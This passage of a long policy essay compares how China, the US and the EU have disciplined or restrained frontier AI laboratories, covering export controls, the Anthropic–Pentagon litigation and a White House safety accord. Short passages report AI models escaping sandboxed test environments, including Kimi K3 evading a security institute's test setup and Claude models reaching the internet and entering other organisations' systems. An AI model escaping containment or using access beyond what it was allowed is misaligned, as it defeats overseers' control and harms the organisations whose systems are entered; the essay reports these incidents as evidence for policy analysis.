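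Her argument is weaker on content, where the rules kept tightening. Since September 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated or Composed Content* (2025) have required online services to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Some labels must be visible or audible to users, and others go into the file's metadata. Labelling adds work for developers but does not limit how capable their models can become.

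### Companion chatbots

In April 2026 the CAC and four other bodies issued rules, effective 15 July, on AI services that imitate human personalities. They cover services offering "sustained emotional interaction" and exclude customer service, work assistance, education and scientific research, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026).

Providers may not encourage addictive use and must give users full control over their personal data. They must remind users after two hours of continuous use, show a warning when someone seems dependent on the service, and intervene when a user is in extreme distress. Xinhua cited a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20% said they only wanted to chat with AI, not real people.

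China's largest AI companies responded by withdrawing products. Their apps had let people create or talk to "agents", which here means chatbots customised with a personality or role. China Money Network's *China's New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026) gives the dates:

- Tencent removed a similar feature in June, and users protested about losing their chat histories.
- Alibaba's Qwen planned to disable humanlike and user-made agents on 10 July and its other agent functions on 15 July.
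- ByteDance's Doubao set 15 July as the end date for its agents and gave users until 15 October to retrieve their data.

The published rules did not require any of this. Doubao attributed its decision to product adjustments, but three competitors withdrew similar features within weeks of the deadline, so the rules are the likely reason. It is easier for a company to remove huge numbers of user-made characters than to check how each one treats a lonely or distressed user. Game companies had also gone beyond the published rules during the licence freeze.

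The state therefore made three leading companies give up a popular feature. They probably lost little, since their general chatbots stayed available and the rules exempted the workplace uses that businesses pay for. Like the three-hour gaming rule, this is good evidence that large companies obey, but it does little to show that Beijing would damage their main business.

### Manus and travel abroad

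In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, which makes AI agents (software that carries out tasks with little supervision). China's commerce ministry reviewed the sale, and a security review led by the state planning agency then resulted in its reversal, as described in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

Beijing was claiming authority over Manus even though the company had already moved to Singapore. Its founders and investors lost the chance to sell the company to one of the world's richest technology companies, and other Chinese founders learned that moving abroad might not free them to sell.

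The veto shows that Beijing will impose a heavy cost on an AI company's owners, but not that it will hold back AI development. Manus built agents and was not one of China's leading model laboratories, and blocking its sale kept its technology from an American competitor. Beijing disciplined Manus's owners for the sake of national strength, whereas it stopped Ant's listing even though the listing would have benefited China's own markets.

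The evidence for limits on travel is weaker. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. By 2026, according to press reports, some AI staff needed permission to travel abroad. It is unclear how many people this affects or how often officials refuse permission. The aim is probably to keep know-how in China, since engineers can take it to a foreign employer.

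### From private talks to export controls

Many Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run the models. This has won them users around the world. In July 2026 Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had spent a month discussing limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). The talks covered the companies' most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to The News International's summary of the report, *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026). Officials were reportedly also considering limits on foreign funding of AI firms.

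Reuters relied on three unnamed people, but later events support its account of the talks on access. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's export-control list, 23 of them related to AI. The draft would ban exports of 14 of the technologies and restrict exports of the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The bans would cover the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve national defence or core government functions.

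For other models, companies would need a licence to export core technology, such as weights and source code. ChinaTalk explains that a model would be covered if it crossed any one of three thresholds:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic calculations that measure computing effort. No released Chinese model is thought to have reached this. The largest took about 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth of the threshold.
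- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, a measure of its size. Four Chinese models qualified in October, among them Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety. The draft names no ranking body, so officials would have wide discretion.

Bloomberg's account of the draft, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026), adds the condition that the model was trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak might endanger national security, the economy or public safety. This could narrow the rule considerably, depending on how officials apply it.

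The thresholds limit only the export of powerful AI. The table shows what a company could do with a model of 3 trillion parameters that met the other conditions.

| Action | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Train the model and offer it in China | Not an export |
| Let foreign customers use it through an app or website | No export licence |
| Release it as open source | Simplified procedure, such as an automatic licence |
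| Run it on the company's own servers abroad | May qualify for an automatic licence |
| License its core technology to a foreign company | Export licence |

The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and keep AI "under human control". The concern about misuse has some force, because a company can block a customer who abuses an online service but cannot recall weights that someone has downloaded. However, the draft would do nothing to control a dangerous model inside China, and it restricts open release less than a private transfer to a foreign company. ChinaTalk classes the rules on frontier models as mainly protecting intellectual property, which fits both of these features better than the ministry's stated reasons do.

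The ministries took comments on the draft for a month, but a temporary duty to register exports took effect immediately. It covers deals already under way, including sales that would put Chinese technology under foreign control. ChinaTalk notes that this would cover a deal like Meta's purchase of Manus. Under the final rules, such a sale would need an export licence even if the company had moved abroad.

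Registration has not stopped leading companies so far. *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (The Business Times, 2026) quotes an account linked to the state broadcaster as saying that both companies completed registration within a week and obtained authorisation for overseas use. The account was defending the policy and had reason to choose reassuring examples. Even if the account is right, the ministry can now use registration to delay or refuse an export, an option it did not have in September.

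### The inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers of using its Claude models without authorisation. It alleged that they had sent requests through fraudulent accounts and collected the answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation. Anthropic counted about 190 million exchanges, including more than 151 million by Alibaba, about 23 million by Moonshot and more than 12.1 million by DeepSeek.

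Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude, so people who thought they were using a Chinese model were sending data to an American company. Asianet Newsable's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Reportedly Face China Scrutiny Over Anthropic Claims* describes two of Anthropic's examples. In one, engineers building a case-management system for a city police force had sent DeepSeek data used to compare a person's movements with police records. In the other, requests to Moonshot involved footage from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu, some near military facilities.

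The CAC then opened an investigation, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* (22 September), which cited people with knowledge of the matter. The regulator summoned all seven companies but soon focused on DeepSeek and Moonshot. Its officials visited their offices and interviewed senior executives and staff, as The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks* (2026) relayed. The officials reportedly feared that military, police and corporate information had reached the United States, which could breach China's data security law.

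The choice of targets suggests that the CAC was concerned about sensitive data rather than distillation. Alibaba accounted for nearly four-fifths of the exchanges, so it would have been the obvious target if the CAC had wanted to punish distillation. Moonshot and DeepSeek stood out because of the sensitive data in Anthropic's examples.

The investigation remains unconfirmed. Stan (2026) writes in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* that neither company had commented publicly by the evening of 22 September, and that the technology site The Next Web had not independently verified the report. Anthropic's allegations should also be treated with caution because it competes with the companies it accused, although the CAC could check them against the companies' own records.

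No penalty or other outcome appears to have become public since. This is weak evidence of how the case will end, because the CAC took more than a year to fine Didi. But within days of Didi's listing, the CAC had barred it from registering new users, and no similar restriction on DeepSeek or Moonshot has been reported. DeepSeek's export registration with a different agency a month later suggests that the inquiry had not stopped its expansion abroad.

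Shares in Chinese AI firms fell after the report of a probe into DeepSeek and Moonshot, before there were any findings. Z.ai's fell by as much as 7.4% in Hong Kong and MiniMax's by 6.3%, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms fall on report of DeepSeek, Moonshot probe*. Alibaba's fell by 4.2%. One fund manager linked the falls to a wider fear that Beijing would examine the industry more closely. The falls were small compared with those of 2021.

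### Limits on what models can do

Chinese officials have discussed the risk of losing control of AI since at least September 2024. A safety framework published that month under the CAC's guidance said future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and seek power. A 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In July 2026 Xi said AI should "always remain under human control".

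The update of 14 September 2026 went further, noting a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build better ones. It said the speed and direction of development demanded "attention and vigilance", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*. These frameworks set out risks and principles, and no developer is known to have been penalised under them.

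In May 2026 the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents, which are the closest thing to a rule on capability. Developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. The guidelines cover how developers supervise an agent but don't limit how capable it may be.

Other work is at an earlier stage. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported that the authorities had begun to build a test for large models, covering problems such as data leaks and false answers. In November officials were preparing safety standards that would apply from development to deployment, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), an automated news summary that gives no timetable. If the final standards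 cover development, they could close the gap that the 2023 exemption left.

In October, Moonshot reduced the ability of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro to carry out cyberattacks by removing related material from the training data, according to the Iranian state broadcaster's news agency, which cited Reuters. The company said it did not want to spread harmful capabilities by publishing the weights. The report mentions no government order, so this is evidence of the company's caution, or of its wish to avoid trouble, more than of state discipline.

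In August, Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, bypassed the restricted environment in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it. This gave regulators a reason to act on safety, but the reported CAC inquiry a month later concerned Moonshot's handling of data, not the incident.

### The measures by purpose

Several measures serve more than one purpose. The table lists each under the purpose that best fits its requirements, which is not always the one officials emphasise.

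| Main purpose | Measure | Evidence | Known effect on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Generative AI rules, 2023 | Published rules | Assessment and filing before release |
| Content | Labelling rules, 2025 | Published rules | Labels on AI-generated material |
| Protection of users | Companion chatbot rules, July 2026 | Published rules and company notices | Three companies withdrew custom chatbots |
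| Data security | CAC inquiry, September 2026 | Unnamed sources | Questioning of staff, no known penalty |
| Foreign ties | Veto of the Manus sale | Official review, widely reported | Owners lost the sale |
| Foreign ties | Permission for travel | Press reports | Less freedom for some staff |
| Foreign ties | Talks on foreign access and funding, July 2026 | Unnamed sources | None directly |
| Foreign ties | Export controls, October 2026 | Published draft, registration in force | Registration before exports |
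| Limits on what a model can do | Agent guidelines, May 2026 | Published guidelines | Duty to supervise agents, no known penalty |
| Limits on what a model can do | Safety frameworks, 2024 to 2026 | Published guidance | None known |
| Limits on what a model can do | Planned safety standards, November 2026 | Secondary summary | None yet |

The export controls are the hardest to classify. The ministry presents them as a safety measure, and they could indirectly limit model size if laboratories stay below 2 trillion parameters to avoid them. But in September, two months after the reported talks, Alibaba announced plans for models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters. Companies also have a reason to release large models early, because the rules would not cover technology that is already public.

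China's measures on its AI developers' foreign ties are the most numerous and include the harshest. Its measures on capability are the most recent and least tested, and none is known to have made a developer lose a product or a sale.

### Has Beijing ordered anyone to slow down?

The known delays to Chinese models came from the United States. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. An American rule that took effect on 19 November also restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. Moonshot, which rents much of its computing power abroad, expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it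 loses that access entirely.

Beijing has publicly opposed a slowdown led by American companies. After the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI backed slower development in September, an editorial in the state-owned China Daily called the proposal "self-serving" and said it was meant to preserve American dominance. Anthropic's chief executive had also called for tighter curbs on Chinese developers, so the objection was more than a defence of racing ahead. But the new safety framework, published the same day as the editorial, showed that Chinese officials recognised some of the same dangers.

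Regulators could have given AI developers private orders without outsiders knowing. The CAC privately asked Didi to delay its listing, and the NPPA never officially acknowledged its freeze on game licences. A broad halt is unlikely, however, because developers have kept releasing models. Moonshot released major models in July 2025 and in January, July and October 2026, and Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in November. A secret order to one laboratory about one unreleased model would be much harder to rule out.

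Beijing has also had less reason than Washington to give such an order, because no released Chinese model is thought to have used even a quarter of the computation that would trigger China's own draft export controls. Beijing may have held back so far because its policy is never to slow its laboratories, or because it judges that none of them has yet built anything dangerous enough to stop.

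## What have democratic governments done about their own frontier AI laboratories?

In February 2026 President Donald Trump ordered every US federal agency to stop using models from Anthropic, a leading American AI laboratory. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Seven months later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined Trump and the leaders of five other companies in signing a voluntary agreement on AI safety.

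### The demand for unrestricted use

The US government had treated Anthropic as a valued supplier. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to US$200 million. These details come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which decided one of the two lawsuits that followed.

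Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its terms for the public. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. Officials answered that no supplier should be able to veto military decisions. The objection has some force, because an army can hardly negotiate each use of its equipment with the manufacturer,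 but it is mainly a reason to buy from someone else. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that treats a company as a danger to national security and shuts it out of defence contracts. Alternatively, he might treat Anthropic as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

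### What the government ordered

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. Trump posted his order on social media at 3:47 p.m. the next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during a six-month phase-out. Hegseth posted his own order just over an hour later. The department then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

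| Measure | Date | What it required | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | 27 February | All federal agencies must stop using Anthropic's technology | Permanent injunction against carrying it out |
| Hegseth's order | 27 February | Military contractors may do no business of any kind with Anthropic | Permanent injunction |
| Designation under Title 10, section 3252 | 3 March | No Anthropic products in the department's national security systems | Permanent injunction |
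| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) | 3 March | No Anthropic products in the department's supply chain | In force, rehearing requested |

Both laws were almost untried. Lawfare knew of only one earlier public use of these powers.

Federal agencies obeyed within hours or days. The General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, suspended access to Anthropic's models, and the State Department told staff to cancel all business with the company. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to express doubts about working with it. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A court suspended most of the measures before anyone could test that estimate.

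### The evidence for a security risk

The department's case rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. He dated it 2 March, the first business day after Hegseth announced the designation. His main claims can be checked against the court record.

| Michael's claim | What the record showed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation | Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the department has it. The government later dropped this claim |
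| Claude might drift or contain hidden biases | A deployed model does not change by itself, and the department and cloud companies test each new one before approving it |
| Anthropic wanted an approval role in operations | At a meeting in December 2025, according to Michael, Anthropic said the department would have to call it for permission to make an exception to its limits |
| Anthropic's leaders questioned the use of Claude in an operation | An unnamed executive had made a comment to a contractor. Amodei told the department before the orders that Anthropic had no objection |

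The third claim contains the most serious concern. A commander who might have to phone a supplier during an operation has good reason to want a different supplier. But the risk comes from the contract terms, and the department could have avoided it by not agreeing to them.

The government also kept trying to work with Anthropic after calling it a threat. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that "we are very close here". In April, White House officials discussed cooperation on Mythos, Anthropic's new model. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it.

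### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic challenged the orders on 9 March in two courts, one for each supply chain law. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the Title 10 designation on 26 March, 27 days after Trump's post. She made the suspension permanent on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. But Anthropic failed to show that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and one of its claims failed against several agencies because they had taken only interim steps.

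The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the other case. On 8 April it refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges, who weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the designation 2–1.

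The two laws define the risk differently, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains.

| | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Title 10, section 3252 | FASCSA |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Hostile intent | Necessary | Unnecessary |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
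| Procedure the department skipped | Serious error | Harmless error |
| Outcome | Anthropic won | The department won |

Much of the disagreement comes from the definitions. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the D.C. Circuit did not dispute that the Title 10 power requires a bad motive, or that Anthropic had none. It held that FASCSA covers a supplier whose product might fail the military for any reason. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought FASCSA also requires malicious intent.

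The majority reasoned that Anthropic could influence what Claude would refuse to do, because the company trains the model and supplies new versions of it. Every AI supplier has that influence, and in the California case the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other models of its kind. The majority also relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied.

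The courts also disagreed about motive, and the different definitions do not explain that disagreement. Anthropic's refusal of a contract term is a sufficient reason for the department to stop buying Claude. It does not explain why Hegseth barred army suppliers from using Claude even for unrelated work such as accounting, or why he first raised the designation only after the dispute became public, although the same two limits had been in Anthropic's terms for two years. Lin's account fits these wider measures better. The D.C. Circuit was judging only the narrower designation, and the contract dispute is a more plausible explanation for that.

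Neither case had been finally resolved by late November. In August Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's ruling. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case, arguing that the decision exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the government opposed a rehearing on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to one. This forecast rests on thin evidence, namely three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

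One valid designation is enough to keep Claude out of defence work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says that the government "only had to win once" to create risks for contractors that rely on Anthropic. According to Mondaq, contractors have to remove Anthropic's products only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

### A comparison with Ant

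The dispute resembles the halt of Ant's share offering in several ways. The Chinese authorities acted ten days after Jack Ma criticised financial regulation, and Trump acted one day after Amodei's public refusal. Both governments used powers that did not require them to prove an offence first. The Chinese lending rules appeared the night before the listing stopped, and Michael wrote his justification after Hegseth had announced the decision. A democratic executive can therefore act against a leading firm at least as quickly as the party-state did.

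Anthropic then got a hearing of a kind Ant never had. It obtained the government's internal memo, Michael's email to Amodei became evidence, and within a month a judge had suspended the broadest orders. Anthropic also kept its access to investors, whereas Ant remains unlisted. It listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November in one of the largest share offerings in history, according to a Romanian newspaper report, Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The defence ban was still in force at the time.

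The courts could not give Anthropic its military business back, because Lin left the Defense Department free to choose another supplier. A laboratory that got most of its income from government contracts would have had much less to gain from suing.

The government's purpose matters most for judging how it might treat a dangerous model. None of its orders restricted what Anthropic could train, how capable its models could become or whether it could sell them to the public. The department wanted fewer limits on the use of AI, and Hegseth considered forcing Anthropic to supply the model without them. The case is good evidence that the US government will hurt a leading laboratory that defies it, but provides none that it would slow one down.

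The case also shows less willingness to accept losses than the size of the penalties suggests. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers. Where several laboratories compete, a government can punish one and buy from its rivals. When Anthropic produced a model that was unusually useful for cybersecurity, other parts of the government wanted it despite Trump's order.

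### The White House accord

On 29 September, four days after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "AI" and that day ordered federal agencies to adopt it.

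The two-page text asks each company that trains and deploys frontier models to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from breaking into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
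3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The controls address a weakness that the companies themselves had reported. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models got out of a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had also reported incidents. An outside evaluator might notice a badly isolated test environment that the company's own staff had missed.

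But the accord creates no new legal duty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it neither appoints a common auditor nor sets a single testing method. A company could choose a lenient auditor, and two companies could pass under different standards. The auditor reports to the company's own board, and the accord gives the government no power to stop the board from releasing a model despite a bad report.

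Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The text is slightly more open to regulation. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

Chinese game companies made a similar pledge in 2021, but they were already subject to the three-hour rule and the licence freeze. The American companies signed under no comparable rule, so the accord tests their willingness to restrain themselves and reveals little about the government's willingness to discipline them. In February, the administration used some of its strongest procurement powers to remove a laboratory's safety limits, but it relied on a promise when it wanted laboratories to add some.

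### State laws

California, where several of the leading laboratories are based, came closer to giving its officials the power to hold back a model. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely. It would also have barred them from releasing any that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

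In his veto message, he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He also objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how dangerous their use was, so protecting the industry was not his only stated reason. Many AI companies and investors had lobbied against the bill.

A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, with fines of up to US$1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also relies heavily on published safety plans and incident reports. A US$1 million fine is trivial for a company with billions in revenue. The reports may matter more, because officials need to know about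 a danger before they can act on it.

### The European Union and Mistral

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives the European Commission much stronger powers than the American accord or California's law. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for providers of general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, test a model and require the provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's availability or have the provider withdraw it from the European market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and a provider can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

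Most of the laboratories subject to the strictest duties are foreign. Like the fines on Apple and Meta, an order against OpenAI or Google would therefore be weak evidence of a willingness to discipline domestic firms.

Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023, and the German developer Aleph Alpha are better tests. In November 2023, as negotiations on the Act neared their end, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for the models underlying AI services with codes of conduct. Companies that broke the codes would at first have faced no penalty. The three governments argued that Europe needed to be able to compete in AI and that the law should regulate uses of the technology instead of the technology itself. Mistral had lobbied for this approach with the help of Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised the company and owned shares in it.

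The effort only partly succeeded. The December 2023 agreement kept binding duties for general-purpose models, backed by penalties. But it reserved the strictest duties for models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. It also exempted open-source models without systemic risk from some of the paperwork, which benefited Mistral because it published many of its models openly.

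France and Germany were protecting companies that were still small and had no prospect of dominating a market. Beijing made a similar choice the same year when it softened its draft rules on generative AI. But France and Germany had to bargain with the European Parliament and other member states, and neither could remove the binding duties on its own.

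## Would a government that disciplined its platforms also stop a leading AI laboratory?

No government has publicly ordered a leading AI laboratory to stop training a more capable model, so some writers on AI policy use the crackdown to predict whether one would. The Diplomat's *Is China Waking Up to the Dangers of AI* (2024) notes that regulators "swiftly" stopped Ant's share offering once the company had grown too powerful, and predicts more intervention in AI as the dangers grow. The article relies partly on the disputed start-up figures, but its forecast has held up fairly well. It predicted that Beijing would probably stop letting anyone download powerful Chinese models, and in October 2026 Chinese ministries drafted limits on exporting them. It also predicted that Beijing would help Chinese laboratories and try to slow American ones, not that it would order a halt.

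Max Tegmark expects the Chinese and US governments to halt the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology. "They like their power", he said of China's leaders in Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt 'suicide race' of AGI* (2024), and asked why they would let a company build AGI and lose control. Tegmark did not mention the crackdown, but it is the obvious evidence for his view of Beijing.

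*Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay that tests a proposed AI treaty against Chinese politics, draws a less hopeful lesson from Ant. It argues that regulators stopped the company's public offering because the leadership had turned against it, so they might enforce AI safety rules only while the leadership wanted them to. The two readings are compatible, because Beijing can stop a leading firm but a few people at the top decide whether it does.

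### The argument step by step

To get from the crackdown to a halt in AI, six things have to be true:

1. The state hurt companies it prized and kept going as their losses mounted.
2. It would accept comparable losses in AI, which it ranks above consumer services.
3. It has levers that would quickly stop a laboratory from training a model.
4. Its leaders would learn of the danger while stopping could still help.
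5. They would treat danger as a reason to stop even an obedient laboratory.
6. They would keep the halt in place while growth suffered and foreign rivals carried on.

If all six steps hold, the state would halt a dangerous AI project. Suppose the first is certain and each of the others has an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it. The chance that all six hold is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%. These percentages are invented, but an argument can be weak even when each step is plausible. A government might also stop a laboratory for an unrelated reason, such as a quarrel with its founder.

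### Did the state choose its losses?

The record supports the first step, although the leadership did not decide in advance to give up US$1 trillion. In The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, Angela Huyue Zhang explains that any negative signal can make Chinese technology shares plummet, because investors doubt that companies can resist the government. Officials may therefore have expected a much smaller fall. But they continued the crackdown after the losses had become obvious, which is better evidence of their willingness to discipline firms than the size of the losses.

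### AI ranks above online shopping

The crackdown targeted consumer internet companies, while Beijing was still spending heavily on chips and AI. "It's not technology that China is smashing", the economics writer Noah Smith wrote, as quoted in Reason's *China's Big Tech Crackdown Shouldn't Be Cheered by Antitrust Fans*. Zhang observed in July 2021 that the crackdown gave the government leverage to push companies towards cutting-edge technology. On this view, stopping an AI laboratory would work against one of the crackdown's achievements.

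The guest list for Xi's February 2025 meeting with entrepreneurs supports Smith's view. In *China's Tech Tightrope*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Zhang notes that most of the entrepreneurs came from fields such as AI, electric vehicles, clean energy and robotics. They included the founder of DeepSeek, whom few people had heard of a year earlier.

But high priority does not protect a company from state control. Beijing let Manus's owners lose a sale to Meta because it valued the technology. Lobbying had achieved little against the Cybersecurity Law, which leaders treated as a matter of national security. If leaders saw a model as a security threat, its developer might have as little success lobbying. Because AI is a priority, a halt would do more harm, but leaders also watch the sector more closely.

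How much Beijing will restrict AI may depend on how strong it feels. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) argues that the party tightens control when it is confident about technology and the economy, and loosens it when it feels vulnerable.

| Period | Technological confidence | Economy | Policy on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
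| 2020 to late 2022 | High, with Chinese firms leading in facial recognition | Growth of 8.4% in 2021 | New controls on algorithms and deepfakes |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Low after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022, high youth unemployment | Softer rules on generative AI |
| From early 2025 | High after DeepSeek's R1 model | Weak | Uncertain |

China softened its 2023 rules on generative AI after companies and scholars objected, which fits this pattern. When the strict draft appeared, Fortune (2023) presented it as China limiting itself just as Americans were warning that a pause would only help China. A forecast based on that draft would have overestimated Beijing's willingness to restrain its developers.

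Four periods are too few to confirm a cycle, and confidence and growth now lead to different predictions. If Singer and Sheehan are right, the worrying case is a Chinese laboratory that is behind its American rivals but already dangerous. A model can help someone attack a power grid without being the best in the world, and a government has the strongest reason to tolerate such a model when it feels behind.

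### Levers over a laboratory

Beijing's main advantage is speed. The government is "free from the burden of compromise" and can settle its internal differences quickly and secretly, according to Asia Society's *Picking the Rose, Leaving the Thorn*. Beijing stopped Ant's listing and restricted Didi within days, and no court delayed either measure. But a measure against an AI laboratory might stop its sales without stopping it from training models.

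| Lever used on platforms | Nearest equivalent for an AI laboratory | Would it stop training? |
|---|---|---|
| Listing approval (Ant) | Listing approval and state funding | Only if the laboratory runs short of money |
| App removal and a ban on new users (Didi) | Refusal of a model filing, app removal | No, it stops public use |
| Game licences (Tencent, NetEase) | Data-centre permits and electricity | Yes, if officials cut off a site already in use |
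| Rectification orders (Ant) | Limits on buying, renting or using chips | Yes, if they cover chips the laboratory already has |
| Fines (Alibaba, Didi) | Fines under data or content laws | No |
| Summoning executives (Ma) | Summonses and limits on travel | Only if managers give in |

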